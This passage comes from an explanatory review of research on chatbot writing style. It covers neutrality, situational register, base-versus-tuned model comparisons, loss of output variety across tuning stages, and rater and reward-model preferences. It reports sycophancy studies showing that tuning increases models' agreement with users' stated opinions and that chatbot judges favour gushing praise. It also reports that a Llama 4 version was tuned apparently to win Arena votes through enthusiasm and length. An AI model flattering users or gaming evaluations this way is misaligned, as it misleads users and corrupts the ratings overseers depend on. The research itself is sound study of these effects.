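An answer can therefore take no side and still use wording that isn't neutral. A chatbot asked about rent control, for example, might recommend no policy yet call every option "crucial" or "promising". A reader who checks only whether the answer picks a side would miss the bias in its wording.

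Leaving out the context doesn't make a model impartial either. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better vibes. The models answered with no context, or while working on a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. With no context, all five favoured richer countries, such as France and Japan, more than they did on average across the five conditions. When working on the video blog script, all five favoured them less than average. This shows that a model's answer without context is not the midpoint of its answers in other settings. The experiment can't show how often the models would have declined to answer, because they had to choose.

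### Answering strangers

The situational claim deserves more credit. A librarian might reply to a stranger's email: "Thank you for your enquiry. The 1911 census may be a good starting point, as it includes occupations. Please let us know if you need further assistance." The reply is polite, hedged and impersonal, and it doesn't mention the librarian's own family history. Help-desk staff and encyclopedia editors write in similar ways for good reasons. Like a chatbot, they don't know the reader, they represent an institution, and they write for people who want information more than company.

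Models also change their style when the situation changes. Trhlik and colleagues found that answers without context were formal and hedged, while those in Reddit and video blog settings had five to ten times as many contractions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* notes that models can take on many personas and that the resulting texts vary in style.

Answering strangers' questions does not by itself make people write like chatbots. The forum users in Cheng and colleagues' study of personal advice were much more direct than the models. But neither that study nor Zhao and Hawkins's compared chatbots with people whose job is to be courteous to the public, such as librarians, whose politeness might be a much closer match.

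Chatbots also differ from each other, although they are all in the same situation. The benchmark describes a consensus that ChatGPT and Gemini each have their own default style, much as individual people do. A habit can also fade while the situation stays the same. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that GPT models' word preferences were mostly stable across versions, but newer models had a weaker preference for "delve".

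Studies that give people and models the same task are more informative. GPT-4o overused nominalizations even when Reinhart and colleagues told it to match the style of a human text. In the self-driving car experiment, students and models revised the same drafts with the same expert feedback, but the models cut far more pronouns and added far more adjectives. The students were revising their own work, though, so professional copy-editors would have been a fairer comparison.

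The wording of the request matters here too. The revisions that Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal" came from a prompt to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is hardly a request for minimal edits. When they asked only for grammar corrections, and gave the models no expert feedback, the essays' meaning changed much less:

| Model | Change in meaning, "minimal" rewrite | Change in meaning, grammar only |
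|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.240 | 0.051 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.039 |

A chatbot can evidently leave most of an essay alone if the user asks for something narrow enough.

Even when people and models write in the same register, models tend to use nouns more densely, along with more "-ing" clauses, more expressions of approval and a recognisable set of favourite words. The situation chatbots write in, that of answering enquiries, is a poor explanation for these differences. It better explains their impersonality, since few people who answer enquiries for a living have reason to tell anecdotes, and it might explain much of their politeness.

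### Why the style can still feel neutral

Readers who find chatbot prose neutral may be noticing how little it reveals about who wrote it. People's wording gives clues to their age, politics and temperament, and AI revision weakens those clues. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied this effect using more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

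In one experiment, they took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had three models revise them. They then measured how much the texts varied in linguistic complexity. If the variance falls, simple texts and complicated ones have become more alike. The researchers put the statistically significant reductions at 21–50%. The variances they report for two of the requests give these changes:

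| Model and request | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, fix syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, fix syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B, fix syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases, although Gemini's 16% reduction was not statistically significant. The exception was Llama 3, which made the abstracts more varied when asked to fix their grammar. The revisions kept most of the original content, and across all the datasets 87% of them scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. All three models are several generations old.

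Variance also fell in real stories, abstracts and local news after ChatGPT's launch. This is weaker evidence because the abstracts were growing more alike before the launch, and the amount of AI writing in local news did not predict the change.

The revisions made texts less varied, as they would if chatbots wrote average prose, but they also shifted texts towards particular kinds of author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer authors' traits from their original writing, then ran them on the revised versions. The classifiers' accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average but stayed above chance. They became more likely to classify an author as older, male or a Democrat, even when a Republican had written the text. The revisions may only have shared some wording with authors of those kinds, but truly average prose would not lean towards any of them.

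When these personal marks fade, a text can seem to come from nobody in particular, just as people with their country's prestige accent often think they have no accent. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) defines style as an individual's language habits, as distinct from register. In that sense, AI revision does remove style. But it also adds habits that many other texts share, so a text can be recognizable as AI-revised even when the writer's own habits are hidden.

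One chatbot answer may seem neutral because each word is correct and ordinary. The pattern becomes obvious only after many answers. Chatbot prose may also come to seem more normal as it spreads. Sourati told the University of Southern California's Dornsife college that language models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech".

Sourati and colleagues did not ask readers how neutral the revised texts seemed, so this explanation remains a guess. The closest evidence comes from the essays about money. Compared with people who wrote without AI, people who relied heavily on it felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with the result.

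## What changes when a base model is tuned

The most direct way to find out whether tuning produces chatbot style is to compare a tuned model with its base model. Suppose a chatbot opens 60% of its replies to beginners with a compliment, while people do so 10% of the time. If the base model also does so 60% of the time, tuning is not the cause, but if it does so 10% of the time, the habit must have developed later. Comparing chatbots only with people can't distinguish these two cases.

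### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

This reasoning assumes that researchers run the two versions in the same way, but most give each a different prompt, as in the OLMo story comparison. A shared prompt would put one version at a disadvantage. A tuned model given only the opening of an essay may begin with "Sure! Here is...", and a base model given a request may copy the request's wording. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) reduced this problem in *Gemma Needs Help* by having both versions finish the same partly written answers.

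Sampling can also matter. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely one. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found no systematic effect of temperature on style, with one large exception. When GPT-3.5 Turbo simply continued texts, it matched human style very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last in the English ranking at 0.

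Base models also produce more unusable text. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested how optimistic models' forecasts are and required answers in a fixed format. The tuned version of Mistral Small 24B always used the format, but the base version used it only 11% of the time. If those usable answers differ from the rest, they misrepresent the base model.

These problems could make tuning look more or less important than it is, but chatbot text in the base model's training data can only make it look less important.

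### The same openings in five genres

Anand and colleagues ran the comparison with eight pairs of base and tuned models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The models continued 500 openings, 100 each from scientific abstracts, Reddit fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles.

They first measured how much each continuation overlapped with existing text. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears verbatim in a 3.5-terabyte collection made up mostly of human writing from before 2023. They then averaged the lengths of these runs, so a text full of phrases that people have already written scores high.

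| Genre | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Creative fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

In every genre, people scored highest, base models second and tuned models lowest. The order was the same on a stricter measure, the share of words in matching runs of at least ten words. In news articles, that share was 55% for people, 25% for base models and 12% for tuned models.

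The gap between people and base models is hard to interpret, because the training data includes the kinds of source that the human texts came from and probably many of the texts themselves. The gap between base and tuned models is more informative, but it may not be purely stylistic. The base models received 75–100 tokens of the original text, while the tuned models received a description of the topic and the first 50 tokens, and a longer opening makes it easier for a model to recite a passage it has memorised.

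The second measure was how often AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, flagged the continuations. Pangram, the most accurate detector, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the tuned models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Length can't explain the gap, because Anand and colleagues matched the texts for length. They had also removed broken base texts. To check the effect of the prompt, they gave three tuned models the same raw text as their base versions. The tuned models' detection rates were still higher, by 51 percentage points for Llama, 31 for Qwen and 90 for Gemma, so the prompt explains only part of the difference.

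Base models' writing can usually be distinguished from people's, despite the flag rate of 9.2%. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on base models' texts, could usually do it. Detectors are made to catch chatbot text and are presumably trained mainly on that, so they can miss other differences from human writing. Although base models sound less like chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the tuned model's continuation in about 94% of paired comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance.

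Anand and colleagues could also locate part of the shift inside many of the models. They acknowledge that they can't attribute it to any one component of tuning, such as the instruction data, the preference data or the chat format. Their two measures don't identify particular traits either, so a detector may be reacting to heavy use of nouns, a cheerful tone or something no reader would notice.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) tested how well models predict existing text. The tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B were worse at this overall than their base versions but better at predicting conversational phrases, which hints at what tuning adds.

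### English, Czech and the effect of genre

The *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measures style more directly, using Biber's dimensions, and base models did well on it. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style in English. On average, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differ. The older davinci-002 also did very well, especially in avoiding the overly explicit references that most other models produced.

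These two results also indicate that chatbot text in the training data had not ruined base models as imitators of people by 2024, though that may not hold for base models released since. Davinci-002 was trained on data without such text, while Llama 3.1's training data may have included a good deal of it, and Llama 3.1 still imitated people better.

The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts. Its continuations of these texts clustered near the informational end of the scale from involved to informational writing, although the human originals varied widely.

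The benchmark also found an effect of genre, but the evidence is weakened by the lack of a true base model in the comparison. It compared two modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that continues text and one that answers in a chat, and both belong to a model that had already been through preference tuning. Nearly all the change on the involved and narrative scales came from fiction, while news and academic texts stayed fairly stable. This would make sense if tuning pushes everything towards a dense, informational style, because news and academic prose are already close to it. Anand and colleagues' overlap scores show a different pattern, with tuning reducing overlap most in news articles and scientific abstracts.

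The benchmark could not properly compare base and tuned models in Czech, because neither davinci-002 nor either version of Llama 3.1 produced usable Czech. The evidence that tuning changes style is therefore almost entirely about English. Claude 3 Opus came closest to human style in Czech, but it was still about as far from it as the worst models were in English.

### Two generations of news writing

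*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* examines grammar more closely. The study gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. It used base models from 2023 with articles from that period, and newer tuned models with articles from 2025. A program based on a detailed grammar of English then analysed each sentence.

| Writer | Average sentence length, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
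|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

The journalists' writing hardly changed between the two periods. The base models wrote somewhat shorter sentences than the journalists, while the tuned models wrote longer sentences and almost no short ones. The journalists used the widest range of grammatical constructions, and the tuned models used the narrowest.

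The results for word types were less expected. The researchers sorted words into fine grammatical categories, such as verbs that take an object. The base models used a more varied mix of these categories than the journalists did, and the tuned models used a less varied mix than either. So base models can differ from people in the opposite direction from chatbots.

Constructions typical of the tuned models included adjectives before nouns, "-ing" phrases and pairs of nouns. One tuned model wrote, "A look back at her career reveals a dedication to authenticity and detail." Personal pronouns were more typical of the base models. These differences fit the dense style that Reinhart and colleagues found, but several of the study's examples of pronouns come from quoted speech. A model can use fewer pronouns just by quoting fewer people, and GPT-4o quoted very few.

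The two groups of models differ in company, size, age and prompt as well as in tuning. The prompt for the tuned models asked for a paragraph of two or three sentences, which may have encouraged long sentences. The closest match between the groups is Mistral 7B, which appears in the first as a base model and in the second as a later, tuned version of the same size. Its average sentence grew from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens, and its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%. Size can't explain these changes, but the prompt or the newer version could.

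### Where variety disappears

All these comparisons treat tuning as a single step, though it has several. Open models let researchers examine the model between steps, and most who have done this measured variety, meaning how much a model's answers to the same request differ.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and questions about values. They then converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the answers were.

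Olmo 3 comes in several lines. "Think" models reason at length before answering, and "Instruct" models answer directly. "RL-Zero" models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning or DPO. The table gives each stage's effect on variety in percentage points, with the base model's variety as 100%.

| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
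|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety collapses at instruction tuning in the Think line and at DPO in the Instruct line. The Instruct line starts from the instruction-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's variety, rather than from the base model itself. Training on a new set of examples raised its variety to 62%, then DPO cut it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%. This explains why the conclusion about the Instruct line seems to contradict the table, where instruction tuning has the larger effect. DPO caused the largest loss in the steps that belong only to the Instruct line, but the steepest fall on the whole path from the base model came from the Think line's instruction tuning.

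The training data may explain why the same method had such different effects. Two other models wrote the Think line's examples, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources. The Think models' answers were no more varied when the researchers suppressed the reasoning, so reasoning before answering is not the cause.

An older model, OLMo 2 7B, also lost variety mainly at this stage. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tested how well a separate model could predict one of its answers after seeing nine others to the same prompt. The more alike the answers are, the easier the last one is to predict. They combined this with a measure of how plausible each answer was, so that gibberish would not count as variety, and cut the answers to the same length. On everyday requests, the variety score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after instruction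 tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 in the final model. Instruction tuning accounted for about three quarters of the loss.

Instruction tuning is the most likely main cause of the loss of variety in OLMo models, though not necessarily in others. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research that found variety in story writing fell most during direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Why variety is not the same as style

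A measure of variety doesn't measure how polite, cheerful or impersonal a model's writing is. If a model were asked ten times for a farewell note to a colleague, the notes could all be warm and polite but still vary widely because each recalled a different shared moment. The model could also write "Good luck in the new job" all ten times, with no variety and little warmth.

Tuning can still change variety and average style together. If a base model writes a mixture of blunt, funny and warm notes, and tuning leaves only the warm ones, variety falls and average warmth rises. Variety would fall just as much if tuning left only the blunt notes, but average warmth would fall too. Loss of variety also makes a style easier to recognise, because readers keep seeing the same version of it.

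Variety also has several forms, which can move in opposite directions. The Think model's stories scored higher than the base model's for variety of wording (0.80, up from 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20, down from 0.54), so it was telling similar stories in different words. Some of the variety that tuning removes is error. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions.

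### Politeness and emotion at each stage

Few studies measure politeness or emotion at every stage of tuning. Zhao and Hawkins compared base and tuned models on tactful answers, with mixed results, but did not look at the stages in between. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* tested seven tuned models in five registers, and none matched the human mix of grammatical features, even when shown up to three human examples. The paper leaves it to future research on fully open models to find which stage of training introduces these differences.

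Researchers have traced sycophancy more closely. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested models from four open projects and found that tuning made all of them more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. The sharpest rise was at DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating an opinion grew from 19 to 42 points. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) scored how closely earlier versions of OLMo 3 7B resembled the finished model in their pattern of sycophancy. On one set of questions, the Think line scored 0.92 after instruction tuning, while the Instruct line scored 0.46 after instruction tuning and reached 0.92 only after DPO. The two lines therefore seem to acquire their final pattern of sycophancy at different stages, much as they do with variety. The timing may differ for politeness, which is not the same as agreeing with a user.

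*Dual Optimal* (2026) compares Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. The model's empathy rating rose from 0.97 to 1.77, while its rating for resisting sycophancy fell from −1.93 to −2.77. The comparison has no base model, so it can't show how much empathy instruction tuning had already added. Training on example answers can add warmth without preference tuning. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* rewrote answers to be warmer while keeping the same content, then trained models on them. Most of the increase in warmth came within the first two passes through the data.

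The best evidence that tuning changes emotional expression concerns distress. Soligo and colleagues gave models tasks, some of them impossible, and repeatedly told the models their answers were wrong. Google's Gemma 3 27B often responded with despair and self-criticism. In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of its runs reached a high level of negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models from other companies. These outputs are emotional marking, though they don't show that Gemma feels anything.

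To find out where Gemma's distress came from, Soligo and colleagues took 20 of its distressed answers and cut them off at or before the first emotional words. They had Claude paraphrase these openings to make them less typical of Gemma, then had the base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo finish them. The three base models expressed fairly similar amounts of distress. Tuning increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was still neutral, 6% of tuned Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2% of base Gemma's and none of tuned Qwen's or OLMo's.

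The emotional effect of tuning therefore depends on how each developer carries it out. When Soligo and colleagues trained the tuned Gemma further with DPO, a form of preference tuning, on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, its rate of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. This shows that preference tuning can control emotional marking, but not which stage of Google's own training made Gemma produce frustrated responses so readily.

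Other habits also vary by developer and training stage. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B used a few em dashes before tuning and none afterwards. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up from their instruction data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not remove them.

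### The missing experiment

Part of the gap would be easy to fill. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 already have a public version for each training stage, so researchers could give every version the same requests and measure politeness, emotion and impersonality in the answers. This would show at which stage each trait appears in those models.

It would not show why. Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so its effect is mixed up with what the model inherited. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which studies values instead of style, deals with this by training models along five paths. They are instruction tuning alone, instruction tuning followed by DPO, instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and instruction tuning followed by both, in either order. An experiment on style could use the same paths and also vary the data:

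| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The base model and the model after each stage | When does the trait appear? |
| Instruction tuning on answers by people and by chatbots, with the same content | Do models copy the trait from their examples? |
| DPO on ordinary pairs and on pairs rewritten to have the same tone | Does the trait come from raters' preferences about tone? |
| DPO before and after reinforcement learning | Does a stage's effect depend on what came before it? |

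Ideally, the base model would have learned only from text written before chatbots became common. The prompts should include requests for feedback on someone's work, requests for personal advice and plain factual questions, since people are polite in different ways in each. Every version would continue from the same neutral opening, as in Soligo and colleagues' study, and the researchers would compare answers of similar length. The human answers should include some by people who deal with the public for a living, such as librarians.

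Most of the measures already exist. Researchers could label politeness strategies by hand, as Zhao and Hawkins did, and measure impersonality by counting Biber's features. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* measures warmth with a validated score based on how much more likely a text becomes when it follows a description of a close, warm relationship. Emotion would need separate counts for the writer's feelings and the reader's, which standard classifiers don't provide. Researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

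A base model might hedge in 20% of its feedback. If that rises to 50% after instruction tuning on chatbots' answers but stays at 20% after tuning on human-written answers, the model learned the habit from other chatbots. If it rises only after DPO on ordinary preference pairs, and not after DPO on pairs matched for tone, the habit comes from raters' preferences. If the base model already hedges in 50% of its feedback, the habit comes from the original training text.

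## What raters and reward models prefer

If preference tuning made chatbots polite, upbeat or impersonal, raters' choices should favour answers written that way. In Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, evaluators preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons, but that figure can't show which features they liked. Large collections of rated answers are more useful because they contain enough pairs to examine each trait separately.

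### Forty traits in three sets of ratings

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined three public collections of chatbot answers. The first is 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The second, MultiPref, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. The third, PRISM, contains about 8,000 conversations, mainly about values and controversial topics. For each of 40 traits, such as politeness and formality, Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which answer in a pair showed more of it, or marked the two as no different.

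The researchers' main measure, strength, is relevance multiplied by a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. To calculate kappa, the researchers take the share of those pairs in which the rater chose the answer with more of the trait, double it and subtract one.

In PRISM, for example, one answer was more polite than the other in 58% of pairs, and raters chose the more polite answer in about 63% of those. Kappa is therefore 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26, and strength is 0.26 × 0.58 = 0.15. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero can mean either that raters are indifferent to a trait or that answers seldom differ in it.

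| The answer... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| is longer | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| uses more formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| is friendlier | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
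| uses more personal pronouns | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Chatbot Arena's voters favoured long, well-organised and confident answers, but were almost indifferent to politeness and personal pronouns. PRISM's raters also liked long answers, but they preferred polite and formal language too, and slightly disliked casual language (−0.05). The subject matter may explain the difference, since a casual answer about abortion is more likely to offend than one about spreadsheets.

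The MultiPref results vary with who does the rating. Findeis and colleagues divided the human judgements into four sets, two from experts and two from non-experts. Formal language scored between 0.10 and 0.13 in these sets and 0.17 with GPT-4 Turbo as the rater. (The table's lower figure of 0.08 comes from combining all the human votes.) The preference for long answers was 0.30–0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI raters may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, developers who replace human raters with AI ones may reward formality and length more heavily.

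These scores are correlations, and the traits often occur together. In the Chatbot Arena data, answers that Gemini labelled as more structured, longer and more confident also tended to get its label for being more factually correct. Voters may therefore have picked confident answers because they were correct. Length may also explain part of the preference for politeness in MultiPref, because longer answers have more room for thanks and good wishes.

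Politeness is also hard to label. Two of the researchers compared 101 pairs by hand, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a pair differed in politeness (a kappa of 0.09). AI labellers can also disagree about which model is more polite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 for politeness relative to GPT-4o when Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled their answers, but −0.22 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The MultiPref result does not seem to depend on Gemini's labels, though, since politeness still scored 0.12 when GPT-4o Mini labelled 1,000 of the pairs that experts had judged.

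### Llama 4 Maverick and the pull of enthusiasm

In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. At about the same time, an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues used a published set of the experimental version's answers and gave the same prompts to the public version.

The two versions wrote very differently. Relative to the public version, the Arena version scored 0.97 for length, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.94 for personal pronouns and −0.37 for formal language. These scores measure how consistently the versions differed, not by how much. A score of 0.95 means that the Arena version was more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs, even if the difference was sometimes slight.

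The 2024 votes support the idea that Meta had found out what voters liked for length and formatting, but not for pronouns. The low strength of 0.03 for enthusiasm is a little misleading, because answers differed in enthusiasm in only 18% of pairs. When they did differ, voters chose the more enthusiastic answer about 58% of the time. A model that was more enthusiastic than its rivals in nearly every answer could therefore have gained an advantage that barely shows in the strength score. However, the two versions differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences would have won votes.

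Chatbot Arena's operators evidently thought tone could distort their ranking. In 2025 they introduced "sentiment control", an analysis meant to separate an answer's sentiment from its substance. They had done the same for formatting in 2024. Findeis and colleagues cite both as corrections for features that influenced votes too much.

Raters' preferences in 2024 did not determine the tone of later models. Findeis and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o in the 2026 version of their paper. Both AI labellers rated GPT-5.3 Chat, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less polite than GPT-4o, with scores between −0.07 and −0.57. According to Gemini's labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user's question far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not (−0.03).

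### A dataset where politeness made no difference

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found almost no relationship between tone and preference in HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 answer pairs that Anthropic released in 2022 to train helpful and harmless assistants. Being the preferred answer had a correlation of −0.007 with containing politeness markers and 0.017 with positive sentiment. Preferred answers were slightly more likely than rejected ones to have a joyful or loving tone, and slightly less likely to have an angry one.

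This conflicts less with Findeis and colleagues' findings than it may seem to, because their result for politeness on Chatbot Arena was also close to zero. So the preference for politeness may be real in MultiPref and PRISM and absent elsewhere.

Raters comparing answers in HH-RLHF also have to consider things other than wording, such as safety. In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The preferred answer suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol, while the rejected answer begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake." The rejected answer is arguably more cheerful, but it is also more dangerous. If raters often have to choose between a safe answer and a pleasant one, a preference for pleasant wording could fail to show up in the overall figures.

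Oprea and Bâra's method could also hide a preference. They appear to have compared all preferred answers with all rejected ones, while Findeis and colleagues compared the two answers within each pair. Suppose every preferred answer had one more polite word than the rejected answer in its pair, and the rejected answers were spread evenly from 0 to 20 polite words. Raters would have chosen the more polite answer every time, but the correlation between polite words and preference across all the answers would be only about 0.08, because most of the variation in polite words would come from differences between conversations.

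Shared text may have diluted the result further. Oprea and Bâra give the average length of a preferred response as 956 characters, although the final answers in their examples have no more than a few hundred. This suggests that they measured whole conversations, which are identical in each pair until the last answer. They do not explain how they identified politeness markers, but if they counted them across whole conversations too, most of the markers would have been the same in both conversations of a pair.

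The result is good evidence that a simple count of polite words can't predict which answer raters chose in this dataset. It is weaker evidence that those raters didn't care about tone, because Murthy and colleagues' results suggest that tuning on ratings like these can make models kinder.

### Do people want chatbots to sound human?

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) examined something closer to impersonality, using more than 400,000 examples. Its measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to calculate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. "Hello!" scores above zero because it is more typical of a person, while computer code scores below zero. Texts with many pronouns, especially "I", score high, and those with long words and analytical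 language score low. The researchers checked the scores against the judgements of four annotators, who agreed substantially on which texts sounded human.

In all five datasets compared, including PRISM, HH-RLHF and an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes, the preferred answers sounded less human than the rejected ones. The differences were only 1–4%, measured by the ratio of probabilities, and they were statistically clear partly because the datasets are so large. PRISM had the largest difference. Greetings were the only PRISM topic where the preferred answers sounded more human, by 3%, but that difference was not significant.

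PRISM's raters therefore seem to have preferred answers that were more polite but less human-like. These preferences are compatible because HumT correlates more strongly with social closeness (0.87) than with warmth (0.45). Cheng and colleagues estimated closeness by comparing how probable a text was after phrases such as "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". In PRISM, preferred answers scored 6% lower for closeness but only 1% lower for warmth. Many people may want a chatbot to be polite without being intimate when they ask it about religion or an election.

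Cheng and colleagues then tested the idea with new raters. They used DPO to train the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which raters had preferred the less human-like answer. For another 500 prompts where the training noticeably changed the tone, three people compared the new model's answer with the original model's. They preferred the new model's less human-like answer in 40% of the comparisons and the original's in 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

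The raters' comments suggest that they were often reacting to something other than tone. Some liked the new answers because they were clearer and less wordy. Others objected to pretence, including one who wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry." Those who preferred the original answers called them friendly and engaging. A chatbot might satisfy most of these raters by leaving out empty pleasantries and claims to have feelings, without using nouns more densely.

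Cheng and colleagues trained a comparison model on 500 preference pairs picked at random, without regard to how human the answers sounded. Its answers sounded less human than the original model's. This suggests that tuning on ordinary preference data, at least from these collections, may make a model slightly more impersonal even when nobody intends it.

The tests that developers use to choose reward models can also favour a particular tone. RewardBench, a popular benchmark, tests whether a reward model scores the correct or preferred answer above the other one. In one set of mathematics problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a reward model could do well just by giving answers that contain "I" lower scores. In the chat section, however, the preferred answers sound more human, and one begins "Sure, I can help with that!"

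### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, varied an answer's length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

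They collected 100 pairs for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three chatbots used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Random choices would conflict about half the time, so the models predicted people's preferences only modestly better than chance when the two answers differed mainly in style.

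Reward models disagreed with people in more than half of cases on jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% on structure, so they seem to have learned people's liking for lists fairly well.

Two of the five features come close to politeness, emotion or impersonality, though none is exactly one of these. In the example of jargon, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "BMI normalization", which is denser and more impersonal as well as more technical. Reward models favored this kind of writing far more than people did.

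The example of sycophancy combines praise with enthusiasm: "It's truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes." People chose sycophantic answers about half the time, and the reward models did much the same. The chatbots acting as judges chose them about 75–85% of the time, so a developer who uses such judges as raters could reward gushing praise that people are, on the whole, indifferent to. But the praise in these examples is so heavy that the result may not apply to a brief "Good question".

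Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Experts use technical terms, so jargon may accompany better answers in ordinary data. In the rewritten pairs, where the jargon added nothing, people liked it less. The reward models had apparently learned to reward jargon itself. Across the five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

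Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected this by training the reward models on additional pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the unwanted features. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement over jargon fell by 17 percentage points, but disagreement over sycophancy rose by about four.

### "Delve", "nuanced" and other overused words

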